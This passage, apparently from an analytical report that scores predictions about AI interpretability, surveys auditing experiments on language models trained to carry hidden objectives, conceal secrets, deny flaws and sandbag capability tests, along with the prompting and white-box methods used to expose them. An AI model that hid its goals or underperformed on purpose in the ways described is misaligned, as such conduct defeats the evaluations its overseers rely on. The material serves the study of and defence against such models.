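When Amodei wrote the essay, Anthropic was a long way from the goal. Its researchers had found about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, and 30 million is 3 per cent of a billion. The researchers had also traced a few circuits by hand and expected there to be millions. Amodei's more direct evidence was a recent auditing game in which several teams found a planted flaw, some using interpretability tools.

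Amodei set the date because he saw interpretability as in a race with AI's growing capabilities. He expected that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, possibly years before his interpretability "MRI" was ready. In 2025 he hoped that limits on chip exports to China would give democracies a lead of a year or two, and that they could spend part of it on interpretability. By 2026 he wanted a slowdown, and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that even an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, lists interpretability among four areas that he thought would benefit from the time. In November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) again named looking inside models as one of the things that decide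 whether people keep control of them. He doesn't concede in these statements that Anthropic will miss its goal, but he doesn't seem to think interpretability is winning the race.

The 2025 essay also makes several predictions without dates. If developers could see well enough inside a model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to break its rules, instead of discovering them one at a time. Scans would probably become a key part of how companies test and release their most capable models. If anyone finds "smoking gun" evidence that AI is dangerous, Amodei thinks it will most likely come from interpretability. This contradicts Segerie, who expected prompting to expose a deceptive model first.

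### The goal in Anthropic's safety roadmap

Anthropic set a smaller goal with a nearer date in a public list of safety targets on 19 February 2026. By 1 October 2026, it would aim to use interpretability in its alignment assessments, which check how its models tend to behave, "in such a way that it produces meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of finished and abandoned targets, records "moderate confidence" for the interpretability parts of the assessments and high confidence for the rest. Confidence was lower for interpretability partly because applying it to a new model might take longer than the time available before release.

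This is a much weaker goal than Amodei's. A tool could miss nine problems out of ten and still provide "meaningful signal" by finding the tenth, if behavioural tests had overlooked it. The words "aim to" weaken the commitment further.

The goal was still in the May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. In July the company changed another part of it, about how quickly to publish updates to the constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. On 19 October, 18 days after the target date, the company retired the whole goal. Anthropic said that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that all recent system cards, the reports that accompany new models, included evidence from it. The company had also tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than it had intended.

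Anthropic marked two other goals "completed" in the same update and this one "retired". It said it wanted to think about which alignment goals are most effective, but not whether interpretability had added anything to behavioural methods, which was the point of the goal's wording. The October version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* has no dated alignment goal. The company still expects to be running systematic alignment audits by the time AI can automate the work of large research teams, which it considers plausible as soon as early 2027. It has also promised to try not to weaken a goal just because it can't carry it out, but outsiders can't tell whether it retired this one for that reason.

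### What the 2027 goal could mean

"By 2027" can mean before 1 January 2027 or before the end of that year, and Amodei never says which he meant. In early December 2026, the stricter deadline is less than four weeks away and the looser one is more than a year away. The end of 2027 is the fairer date because a verdict of failure shouldn't depend on how someone reads an ambiguous phrase. Readers who prefer the stricter date can compare the goal with what the tools could do in December 2026.

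"Reliably" has to cover false alarms as well as misses, because a tool that flags every model never misses a flaw but is useless. Amodei comes closest to defining it when he describes his long-run hope for a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding a wide range of issues, but this covers only misses. Reliability might also require that two teams using the same tool reach the same answer, or that the tool works on the next model without months of rebuilding, or on a deceptive model. A reasonable minimum is that the tool catches a given kind of problem at least nine times in ten and raises few enough false alarms that people still investigate them.

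"Most" presumably means more than half, but it is unclear whether that is half of individual problems or half of the kinds of problem. A tool might find more than half of individual problems only because one trivial kind is very common. Counting kinds avoids this, but it gives a habit of flattering users the same weight as a plan to escape human control. Weighting the count by severity would be better, but nobody has agreed on the weights.

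The brain-scan passage lists as "problems" tendencies to lie or deceive, power-seeking, vulnerability to jailbreaks, and the model's cognitive strengths and weaknesses. The last item would include ordinary arithmetic mistakes, which anyone can find by giving the model sums, so the other items make a more interesting test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separates pervasive misalignment from misalignment that depends on context, and what the company knows about from what it doesn't. A fair test needs some flaws that appear only in rare situations, because behavioural tests are most likely to miss those.

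The goal doesn't specify whether a problem counts if black-box methods found it first. On a generous reading, such a problem counts, because the goal is about what interpretability "can" detect. A tool can show this by rediscovering a known problem, provided the people using it don't know what they are looking for. But Amodei wanted interpretability because a deceptive model's behaviour is poor evidence about the model, and a tool that finds only what behaviour already reveals doesn't meet that need. The best solution is to report both the share of problems that the tool catches and the share that it catches but black-box methods miss.

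### The arithmetic of a fair test

Leike told Filan that he worried less about models not being aligned enough than about nobody knowing how aligned they were. He imagined a company that could earn a billion dollars a week from a model while a few experts kept asking for another week to study it. Those experts would need to know how far to trust their tools, and they would learn less about this from a small test than people tend to expect.

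Suppose researchers plant a flaw in each of n models. If a tool's true detection rate is p, its chance of catching every flaw is pⁿ. A tool that catches half of all flaws has about a 3 per cent chance (0.5⁵) of catching five out of five. That is below the usual 5 per cent limit, so a perfect score on five flaws supports the claim "more than half" at 95 per cent confidence. Four flaws would not be enough, because 0.5⁴ is about 6 per cent. To support "at least 90 per cent" with a perfect score, the researchers need 29 flaws, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 5 per cent and 0.9²⁸ is just over. If the tool misses one flaw, they need considerably more to support either claim.

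| Detection rate to support, at 95% confidence | Flaws needed with no misses | Flaws needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | 5 | 8 |
| At least 75% | 11 | 18 |
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 |

On the loosest reading of Amodei's goal, five planted flaws would be enough for a test. If "most" means more than half of the kinds of problem and "reliably" means nine times in ten for each kind, a test would need about five kinds with 29 examples of each, or 145 flawed models, with no misses. That would give 95 per cent confidence in the result for each kind separately. Having the same confidence in all five results together would take more models.

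All these figures are valid only if the planted flaws are independent and typical of real ones. Five versions of one flaw in the same model provide little more evidence than one. Researchers can plant only flaws they have thought of, and planted flaws may leave clearer traces than those that arise in ordinary training.

Nobody knows how many real flaws a model has, but two teams searching separately can estimate the total the way ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose one team finds 30 flaws with black-box methods, and the other finds 20 with white-box methods, including 12 that the first team also found. The white-box team found 12 of the first team's 30 flaws, or 40 per cent. If it found the same share of all flaws, its 20 imply a total of about 50. If some flaws are hard to find by any method, which seems likely, the true total is higher and the tools find a smaller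 share of flaws than the estimate suggests.

False alarms matter more when flaws are rare. If 100 of 10,000 models have a certain flaw, a tool that catches 90 per cent of flawed models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound ones will flag 90 flawed models and 495 sound ones. Only 90 of its 585 alarms, or about 15 per cent, are correct. For half its alarms to be correct, its false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.9 per cent. A clean result is much more likely to be correct, since only 10 of the 9,415 models that pass have the flaw.

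A company that releases a dozen models a year can investigate every alarm, so a tool may be good enough even if only 15 per cent of its alarms are real. The same tool would not be good enough for monitoring conversations, because if 1 conversation in 100,000 is dangerous, it would give about 5,600 alarms for every real case. False alarms also add up across checks. A scan that makes 20 independent checks, each with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, will flag about 64 per cent of sound models at least once.

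Amodei compares interpretability to the test set in machine learning, the examples researchers keep out of training so they can check a model honestly. He warns against training on a tool's readings, and also against consulting them too often when deciding what to change, because information about the test slowly leaks into training. Retraining until the scan is clean also makes a clean scan less reliable, even if nothing leaks. Suppose a training method always produces a certain flaw and the scan misses it one time in ten. If the misses are independent, a developer who discards each model that fails and tries again has a 65 per cent chance of approving a flawed model within ten attempts. Olah's mulligan therefore needs a much better tool than a single audit does, unless the developer finds out what went wrong before trying again.

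### Five verdicts and some rules

Each prediction gets one of five verdicts, based on the evidence up to early December 2026:

- *Met*: what the author predicted has happened, on an ordinary reading of the words.
- *Partly met*: a substantial part of it has happened, or all of it has happened but only in favourable conditions, such as a laboratory demonstration on a model built for the purpose.
- *Not met*: the date has passed without it, or the prediction has no date and the evidence so far is against it. An undated prediction may still come true later.
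- *Not yet due*: the date is still ahead.
- *Too vague to score*: people who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about whether it had happened.

The verdict is on the prediction, not on interpretability. If Segerie predicted that another method would work better, and it did, the verdict is "met".

When a claim is vague, its meaning comes from what its writer says elsewhere in the same document, such as the list of problems in Amodei's brain-scan passage. If two reasonable readings lead to different verdicts, both deserve a mention. One convincing case is enough for most of Nanda's theories, but it has to involve a model in real use, and it would not show that interpretability helped a lot or often.

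Credit is harder to divide, because investigators normally use several methods together. Interpretability deserves credit for detecting a problem if it found the problem first or in a blind test. It deserves credit for an explanation if it led people to a cause that they then confirmed another way. For example, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English questions in Russian, anyone reading the replies could see the problem, but interpretability helped researchers find the faulty training data. When white-box and black-box teams have worked separately on the same problem, their results are better evidence than anyone's account of which tool mattered.

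Hindsight can make both tools and forecasters look better than they were. Someone who already knows what is wrong with a model can often find a feature that seems to match, so a detection is much stronger evidence if the researchers decided beforehand what reading would worry them. Forecasters should be judged on what they wrote at the time. For example, a success with natural language autoencoders, which appeared in 2026, supports a 2022 claim about interpretability in general, but not one about listing a model's features.

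If a company abandons a goal before its date, the verdict depends on what it had achieved by then, since otherwise anyone could avoid a failure by cancelling early. OpenAI's plan is therefore *not met*, even though its four years run until July 2027. Both of Amodei's dates are *not yet due*. In the year to December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team shifted its priorities towards what *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes as present-day safety work, but the company has not withdrawn the 2027 goal. Anthropic retired the roadmap goal after its date had passed, so the verdict depends on whether interpretability revealed anything about released models that behavioural tests had not.

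## Experiments with planted flaws

Olah's team practised auditing on image classifiers, with planted flaws such as the dog and cat that became a rifle. In March 2025 Anthropic ran the same kind of exercise on a language model. Other groups have since built benchmarks in which AI agents do the auditing and can repeat an investigation hundreds of times.

### The March 2025 auditing game

Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who reused the model in 2026, describe the training. The developers first added invented documents to the model's training text, discussing a paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford, that listed 52 biases shared by all reward models. Some biases were harmless, such as favoring chocolate in recipes, and others were dangerous, such as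 disfavoring advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal this.

Anyone who asked this model for a few recipes might notice the chocolate in them. The auditors had the harder task of finding the one objective behind dozens of such oddities. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams tried without being told the objective, and three found it.

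Three successes among four teams is weak evidence of how often such teams would succeed. If each team independently has a chance p of success, the exact 95 per cent interval for p runs from about 19 to 99 per cent. The lower limit is the value of p at which the chance of at least three successes, 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴, is 2.5 per cent, and the upper limit is the value at which the chance of three or fewer, 1 − p⁴, is 2.5 per cent. If only three teams had played and all had won, the interval would run from 29 per cent (the cube root of 0.025) to 100. These ranges apply only to one flaw in one model. The game included no unflawed models, so it could not measure false alarms.

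Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) helped auditors in this game mainly by leading them to the training data. In later tests with AI auditors, summarised by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the auditors could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the flawed model, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. An auditor who looks up the texts that most activate a suspicious feature may find the documents that caused the problem.

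This is still more useful than a keyword search because an auditor can start from an odd answer, see which features were active, and follow them to the relevant texts without guessing the right search term. But it works only if such texts exist and the SAE has processed them. Anthropic points out that in a real case the harmful data might be extremely rare, or no particular data might be responsible.

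### Why simple prompting tricks did so well

Some of the best tools in later experiments get a model to reveal what it was trained to hide. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. In user persona sampling, which originated in the March 2025 game, the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own. Training a model to keep a secret mostly affects how it answers as an assistant, so the training may not carry over when the model writes as someone else. Both methods are black-box, though ordinary chat interfaces don't usually allow them.

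In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues compared these tricks with white-box tools. They trained models to use information while denying having it. One kind of model gave hints about a secret word but never said it. Another obeyed instructions written in Base64 encoding, and a third tailored its advice to the user's gender, which nobody had told it. A smaller language model then tried to guess the secret. It was told what kind of secret to look for, and in the gender test it had only two options.

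When the auditor asked directly, prefilling and user persona sampling uncovered the secret more than 90 per cent of the time for the encoded instructions and for gender. The white-box tools were SAEs and methods such as the logit lens, which shows what words the model would produce if it stopped at a middle layer. In those two tests they also improved on reading the answers alone, but by less than prefilling and persona sampling did. A model can refuse to answer without representing the secret in its activations, which leaves nothing for the tools to find. Nearly every method failed to uncover the secret word under direct questioning, although prefilling did better when the auditor asked for the word in another language.

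AuditBench makes a similar comparison on a larger scale. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, invented citations, a quiet preference for Russia's interests, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They planted each one in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, in four ways, making 56 models. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, either by having them imitate evasive answers or by a stricter method that also penalised confessions.

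The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always talk to the model, and in each test it had at most one extra tool. At the end it submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and tool, so each overall success rate comes from 896 attempts.

Conversation alone succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool, at 58.0 per cent, was text completion, in which the model continues a piece of raw text outside the chat format. It did this well only when a second AI model wrote a wide variety of openings. The same was true of user persona sampling (53.2 per cent) and prefilling (51.6). Without the helper, all three tricks did no better than conversation. The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the flaw:

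| How the model learned the behaviour, and its training against confessing | Conversation alone | Average of five white-box tools | Text completion with a helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, milder training | 40.2% | 46.9% | 86.6% |
| Documents, stricter training | Not given separately | 3.5 points below conversation | 82.6% |
| Conversations, milder training | About 34% | About 34% | Modest gain |
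| Conversations, stricter training | Not given separately | 3.8 points below conversation | At most 2.1 points above conversation |

These results fit Segerie's prediction that some other method would usually work better, but the comparison somewhat favoured the black-box tools. A model trained on documents about itself is likely to write more of them when given the start of one, so text completion suits these models unusually well. The black-box tools could also use hints from the auditor and write new prompts to follow up a suspicion. Three of the five white-box tools reported only on a fixed set of 50 general prompts, so they could easily miss a behaviour that appears only in special circumstances.

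The auditor also used good evidence poorly. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The SAE picked out features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor went on asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering models towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3 per cent, because steered models often reported faults they didn't have.

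In one case, involving a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, an SAE raised the auditor's successes from 1 run in 16 to 8. But activation oracles, another white-box tool, reached 14, and two of the black-box tools reached 15. For the model that flattered Anthropic researchers, no white-box tool helped. User persona sampling exposed the flaw because the model, when it wrote as a user, repeatedly gave Anthropic as its employer.

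### When a model's answers contain no clue

Prompting tricks depend on the model revealing something in at least one format. The UK AI Security Institute tested what happens when it doesn't. The planted flaw was sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of ability, which matters because developers use such tests to decide how dangerous a model is. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which a red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a blue team had to find those two. The red team also gave some of the models harmless habits to confuse the blue team.

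In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to study the models' answers, try different prompts and use probes to detect deception. It classified one of the five models correctly, whereas coin-flipping would have got two or three right on average. It suspected all three sound models and concluded that only Cedar, which was sandbagging, was fit for release.

Cedar was a version of Llama 3.3 70B that copied a much smaller model unless its prompt contained a password. The red team had trained it to match the small model's probabilities for every possible next word, so its mistakes looked like the honest mistakes of a weaker system. Meanwhile the auditors were 95 per cent sure that a model called Yew was sandbagging. Yew was the small model itself, padded with layers that did nothing. The auditors had an undisguised copy of the same model, which they knew to be sound, for comparison.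 (They probably exaggerated their confidence, because the rules required at least 90 per cent to win.)

Probes gave the best evidence in this phase. The blue team built them by telling each model to play an honest or a dishonest character, showing it true and false statements, and finding the difference in its activations. Cedar's deception scores were high on many of the tests, more consistently than any other model's. But the probes also responded to double negatives. The red team had given one sound model and Oak, the other sandbagger, a habit of using double negatives because it expected these to set off false alarms. The auditors noticed this but couldn't correct for it, so they relied on prompting, which misled them.

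Probes would not have detected Oak's underperformance in any case. Oak underperformed only on a set of hacking exercises, and its deception scores were no higher when it underperformed than when the password unlocked its full ability.

In the second phase, the blue team had 80 more person-hours and could train the models. It trained Cedar on a single correct solution, and Cedar's performance jumped, which exposed it as sandbagging. The team ended up classifying two of the five models correctly. Later analysis showed that the same method would have exposed Oak, but the team ran out of time to try it. Catching Cedar this way doesn't count as a success for interpretability, because the method changes a model's weights without requiring anyone to examine its internals. The method also improved some models that weren't sandbagging, so a jump in performance doesn't prove sandbagging.

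The researchers tried SAEs after the game, when they knew the answers. Cedar and Oak had active features for programming errors, hedging and refusal, which an auditor might well have found suspicious. But in the original Llama model, which had no planted flaw, the most active feature was about refusing unethical requests, although the model had refused nothing. Taylor and colleagues remained divided over whether SAEs would have helped.

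The game had only two sandbaggers and one blue team, far too few to estimate a detection rate. It does show that a white-box tool can detect a flaw that leaves no visible trace in a model's answers, and that such a detection is of little use if the auditors have no good reason to trust the tool.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) insert the activations at places marked by question marks in the oracle's prompt. At each mark, they add the other model's activation v, scaled to the length of the oracle's own activation h, so that h becomes h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

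They trained the oracle on about a million examples of three kinds. In some, it answered questions about a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, it predicted the words just before or after the point where the activations came from. None of the training activations came from a model with a planted secret, so success on such models would mean the oracle had learned a general skill.

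When Karvonen and colleagues reran the secret-word test, the oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the best earlier white-box tool. On the encoded instructions, the oracle scored 59 per cent and the earlier tool 52 per cent, but prefilling remained well ahead of both. The oracle matched or beat the best black-box method on the other two secrets, including the word. A fourth test was to identify the kind of bad advice a model had learned to give. The oracle tied with an older white-box method on this test, and both did slightly better than black-box methods.

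An oracle can also succeed without reading the model's thoughts, by inferring the input text from the activations and answering as anyone with that text could. To test for this, the researchers trained models on facts about invented people and gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. For the open models, it correctly named details such as a favourite food about 14 per cent of the time, against 5 per cent for an untrained model. For Claude Haiku 3.5, the figure was 35 per cent. The oracle must therefore be reading some of the model's own knowledge, but most of its answers were wrong, and it gave them whether or not it had good evidence.

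Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. Their main change was to train the oracle on questions about what a model would write next in its reasoning, chosen so that the text so far would not give away the answer. Their oracle was less vague and made things up less often, but they call the gain in ability marginal and say it still frequently invents details. They also found that in many settings an auditor could learn as much by reading the model's written reasoning.

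Bauer and colleagues made the original oracle's answers much more reliable by asking it the same question ten times and keeping an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. On the secret-word test, 46.6 per cent of single answers were right when the oracle read one well-chosen activation. The agreement rule kept an answer in only 19.4 per cent of cases, but 94.3 per cent of those answers were right. In a thousand cases, an auditor would get 183 correct answers and 11 wrong ones, instead of 466 correct and 534 wrong. For an audit, fewer but more reliable answers are usually better, because a false lead can waste days.

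### How a natural language autoencoder is trained

An oracle learns from questions whose answers the researchers already know, which limits what they can teach it. A natural language autoencoder avoids this limit, since it needs no correct answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train one as follows:

1. They run the model under study on a large collection of texts and save its activations from one layer, each scaled to length 1.
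2. Claude Opus 4.5 reads some of the texts, cut off at random points, and writes a short account of what a language model would be "thinking about" there.
3. The first half of the NLA, the describer, learns to produce this account from the activation. The second half, the rebuilder, learns to produce the activation from the account. At this stage the pair can typically reproduce 30 to 40 per cent of the variation in the activations.
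4. Training on reconstruction then begins. The describer writes a description z of an activation h, and the rebuilder turns z into an estimate ĥ. The error is the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖².
5. The describer's weights shift towards descriptions that led to small errors, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier style. At the same time, the rebuilder learns to make better estimates from the descriptions it has received.
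6. Steps 4 and 5 repeat over many activations, until the pair reproduces 60 to 80 per cent of the variation.

This procedure rewards a description for helping the rebuilder, whether or not it is true, and a false detail can help if it suggests roughly the right subject. In one example, the text was about the history of Korea's Joseon dynasty, and the description falsely claimed that it mentioned a particular historical record. The name would still have helped the rebuilder identify the subject as Korean history. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction most on average, but deleting a false claim on a related subject did more damage than deleting an irrelevant one.

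The accounts in step 2 may also introduce errors, since they are one model's guesses about what another might be thinking. The describer is also a full language model, so it can draw conclusions that were never in the activation. The rate of false claims stayed roughly level throughout training, so more training doesn't seem to help.

An auditor can catch an invented detail about the text by reading the text, but can't check a claim about what the model was thinking in the same way. Trusting recurring themes over single details picks out more of the true claims, though the researchers tested this only on claims about the text.

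The researchers also worried that the two halves might develop a private code that people couldn't read. They found little sign of one, since translating the descriptions into French or rewording them barely affected the reconstruction. There is also some evidence that the descriptions capture information the model acts on. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of Claude Opus 4.6 composing a rhyme, then steered the model with the resulting change in the rebuilt activation. The model's rhyme changed to match about half the time.

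### The March 2025 model, audited again

In the same paper, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the model from the March 2025 game to an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They trained an NLA and an SAE on general text, without the invented documents about reward models. The agent won if it showed that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited known biases in reward models.

According to Anthropic, agents with the NLA found the motive 12 to 15 per cent of the time without seeing any training data, compared with less than 3 per cent for agents without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and found NLA descriptions in which the chocolate was described as an example of a known reward-model bias. This is the clearest advantage for a white-box tool over black-box methods in these experiments, since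 the agent could talk to the model as much as it liked and almost never found the motive that way.

The researchers had some help, however, because they trained the NLA on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model bias. An NLA trained on a later layer, two-thirds of the way through, often described particular biases but never the idea that connected them. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose, and trying several takes a lot of computation. For Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open model from Google, the reconstruction stage alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips.

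Access to the right training data helped agents more than the NLA did. Agents that could search only the text from the first stage of training often searched for "reward model" or something similar and found the invented documents almost immediately, and the NLA gave them no advantage. Agents with access to all the training data did worse because they expected the cause to lie in the later stages and looked there first. The NLA did help these agents.

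A 15 per cent success rate is useful to a developer who can run a hundred audits and follow up every lead, but it is far below the 90 per cent that Amodei's 2027 goal requires on a reasonable reading. It also cannot be compared with the success of three out of four human teams, because the auditors, tools and rules for winning were all different.

### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers usually add a flaw by training a finished model a little more on a narrow set of examples. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that this alters only a small, readable part of the model's activations, whereas a flaw that developed throughout training might be spread more widely.

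Cywiński and colleagues saw the effect in their own work. For a first draft, they trained the secret-word and gender models only on material related to the secret, and white-box tools did unrealistically well on the secret word. When they mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation, the advantage disappeared. If they had published only the first version, the secret word would have looked like a success for interpretability.

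Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones. Researchers trained most of these models to hide their flaws, but many natural flaws are in plain view, as when an early Claude Opus 4.6 answered English questions in Russian. The red team also trained Cedar to sandbag out of habit. A model that sandbagged for its own reasons would probably have to think about when to do it and how badly to perform, and an auditor might find signs of this in its written reasoning or its activations. In a practice round, the red team trained one model on the answers of another that had been told to underperform, and the trained model sometimes made obviously deliberate mistakes. But a capable model with its own reasons to sandbag might notice the auditors' methods and adapt to them, which Cedar could not do.

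Black-box tools came out ahead in AuditBench even though the training against confession penalised words and not activations, which should have handicapped them more than other tools. That is some reason to trust the ranking of the tools, even if the success rates are unrealistic. But black-box tools won because the models revealed their flaws in some unusual format. A model that was better at hiding its flaws might not do so, and the sandbagging game would then be the better guide to how the tools rank.

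The best reason for caution is that results vary widely with how the flaw is planted. Averaged over all the tools in AuditBench, auditors succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, although the 14 behaviours were the same. The difference between planted and natural flaws could easily be as large, and nobody knows which are easier to find.

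### Verdicts from the planted-flaw experiments

- *Auditing: partly met.* White-box tools have helped auditors find flaws that conversation alone missed, including the motive of the March 2025 model. These were laboratory models, and in most of the comparisons a black-box tool did better.
- *Auditing for deception: partly met, but only just.* The probes found signs of deception in Cedar during a blind test. They also gave false alarms and were no use on Oak, and the auditors reached the wrong conclusion.
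- *Eliciting latent knowledge: not met.* Oracles and NLAs can sometimes extract what a model knows but won't admit, so a reader who takes the theory to mean only this could call it partly met. But none of these experiments tried the penalty on long explanations that Nanda's entry describes.
- *Training AIs to interpret other AIs: partly met.* AI agents now use interpretability tools to audit other models, and an NLA is itself a model trained to interpret another. Nanda had in mind trustworthy AIs examining more powerful ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is much more capable than the model it audited, and when Cywiński and colleagues used auditors smaller than their targets, they had to tell them what kind of secret to look for.
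- *Tech-tree level 4, reliably telling whether a non-deceptive model has a property anywhere in it: not met.* No white-box tool came close to finding every planted flaw, and none could show that a sound model was free of them.
- *Tech-tree level 7, detecting deceptive alignment as it develops, even if the model tries to hide it: not met.* All these audits examined finished models. The rules of the sandbagging game also barred the red team from training its models to defeat white-box tools, so even Cedar was an easier target than the models Hubinger had in mind.

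## How much of a model can be explained, and do the tools beat simpler ones

When an auditor misses a planted flaw, either the auditor or the tool may be at fault. Researchers can test the tools more directly by measuring how much of a model the tools explain, the subject of level 1 of Hubinger's tech tree. They can also compare a tool with a simpler method on the same task.

### Counting features

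The 30 million features found in Claude 3 Sonnet are about 3 per cent of Amodei's guess of a billion or more concepts, but this percentage is only a rough guide to how much of the model has been explained. Nobody has counted a model's concepts, and the number of features found depends partly on how large a dictionary researchers choose to train. In 2023 Anthropic said that a larger dictionary gives a finer view of the model. A higher count can therefore come from splitting old features into narrower ones, without covering anything new.

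A count of features also doesn't measure whether they are readable. To score readability, researchers usually have a language model label each feature, test how well the label predicts where the feature is active, and average the results over all features. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, pointed out that this average can mislead. If nearly every feature in a dictionary stood for one particular pair of adjacent words, and a few unreadable features accounted for most of the reconstruction of the activations, the average score would be excellent even though nobody could read the features that matter. They suggested giving more weight to features that are active more often.

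### What a reconstruction loses

A better test of coverage is to replace the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, run the later layers as usual, and measure how much the loss rises. The loss is higher when the model is worse at predicting text. A common score compares this rise with the rise from replacing the activations with zeros. Using zeros raises the loss enormously, so an SAE can score well and still leave the model much weaker.

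Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a more demanding measure in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). They trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced those activations with the SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

A small rise in loss can equal a large cut in training, because loss falls very slowly as training grows. As a simplification, suppose that loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the computing power used in training and the exponent is typical of language models. Cutting C to a tenth then raises the loss by only 12 per cent, since 10^0.05 is about 1.12. A tool that adds 12 per cent to the loss therefore reduces a model to the level of one trained with a tenth of the computing power, even though the tool may seem to capture nearly everything. Greenblatt's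 standard, that a model built from explanations should perform like one trained with 90 per cent of the original computing power, would allow a rise of only about 0.5 per cent.

Reconstruction is also an easier test than the one Greenblatt had in mind, because it uses the exact strength of every feature and doesn't depend on whether anyone understands the features. The research group EleutherAI tried something closer to Greenblatt's test in *Can We Partially Rewrite Transformers in Natural Language?* The researchers replaced one block of a model's neurons with a transcoder and had a language model write an explanation of each transcoder neuron. Another language model then predicted each neuron's activation from its explanation and the surrounding text, and the researchers put those predictions into the model. The loss rose about as much as when they replaced the block's output with zeros,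 so these explanations were almost useless as a substitute for the real computation, though longer or better ones might do more.

### Attribution graphs and rival explanations

Attribution graphs cover more than one layer and show how features interact. Lindsey and colleagues reported in 2025 that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The Dallas prompt is one of the successes. The people who developed the method chose the prompts and judged which insights were satisfying, so the share could be quite different for the long, messy conversations that matter in an audit. Each graph also explains only one prompt, so explaining a quarter of prompts is much less than explaining a quarter of the model.

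Even a satisfying explanation may have equally good alternatives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a tiny network whose input X is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy X, and the output Y is 1 if either component is 1. Researchers often test a proposed circuit by switching off everything outside it. In this network, the circuit with only A, the circuit with only B, and the full circuit with both all pass perfectly. Preferring smaller circuits rules out the full circuit but doesn't help choose between A and B, because they are interchangeable.

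A different experiment does settle the question. If researchers force A to be 1 while X is 0, the real network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. This experiment is easy to find in such a small network. Large models have many backup routes that operate only in some contexts, and researchers don't know beforehand which interventions will distinguish the rival explanations. The Dallas graph, with its two routes to "Austin", shows a mild form of this problem.

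### The dispute about neurons

SAEs became popular because single neurons seemed unreadable, a problem Anthropic called a serious roadblock when it announced its SAE results in 2023. Later evidence suggests that researchers may have given up on neurons too soon. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), from the non-profit research lab Transluce, released a description of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Transluce found that, by automated measures, the descriptions were about as good as a human expert's.

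In another project involving Transluce researchers, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in 2026 that they could build circuits from neurons that were as small and as accurate as circuits built from SAE features. Part of the improvement came from using the neurons themselves. Earlier comparisons had used the output of a block of neurons, where the model has already mixed the neurons' signals together. About a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model chose a singular or a plural verb. On questions like the Dallas one, the team found small groups of neurons for steps such as getting from the city to the state, and could change the answer by steering them.

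Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability, went further in autumn 2026 and described neurons as "already clean". In a reply on the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, sums up the company's case in three points:

- Very few neurons matter at any moment. Goodfire studied mixture-of-experts models, which send each word through only some of their blocks of neurons. Removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations raised the loss by just 2.9 per cent.
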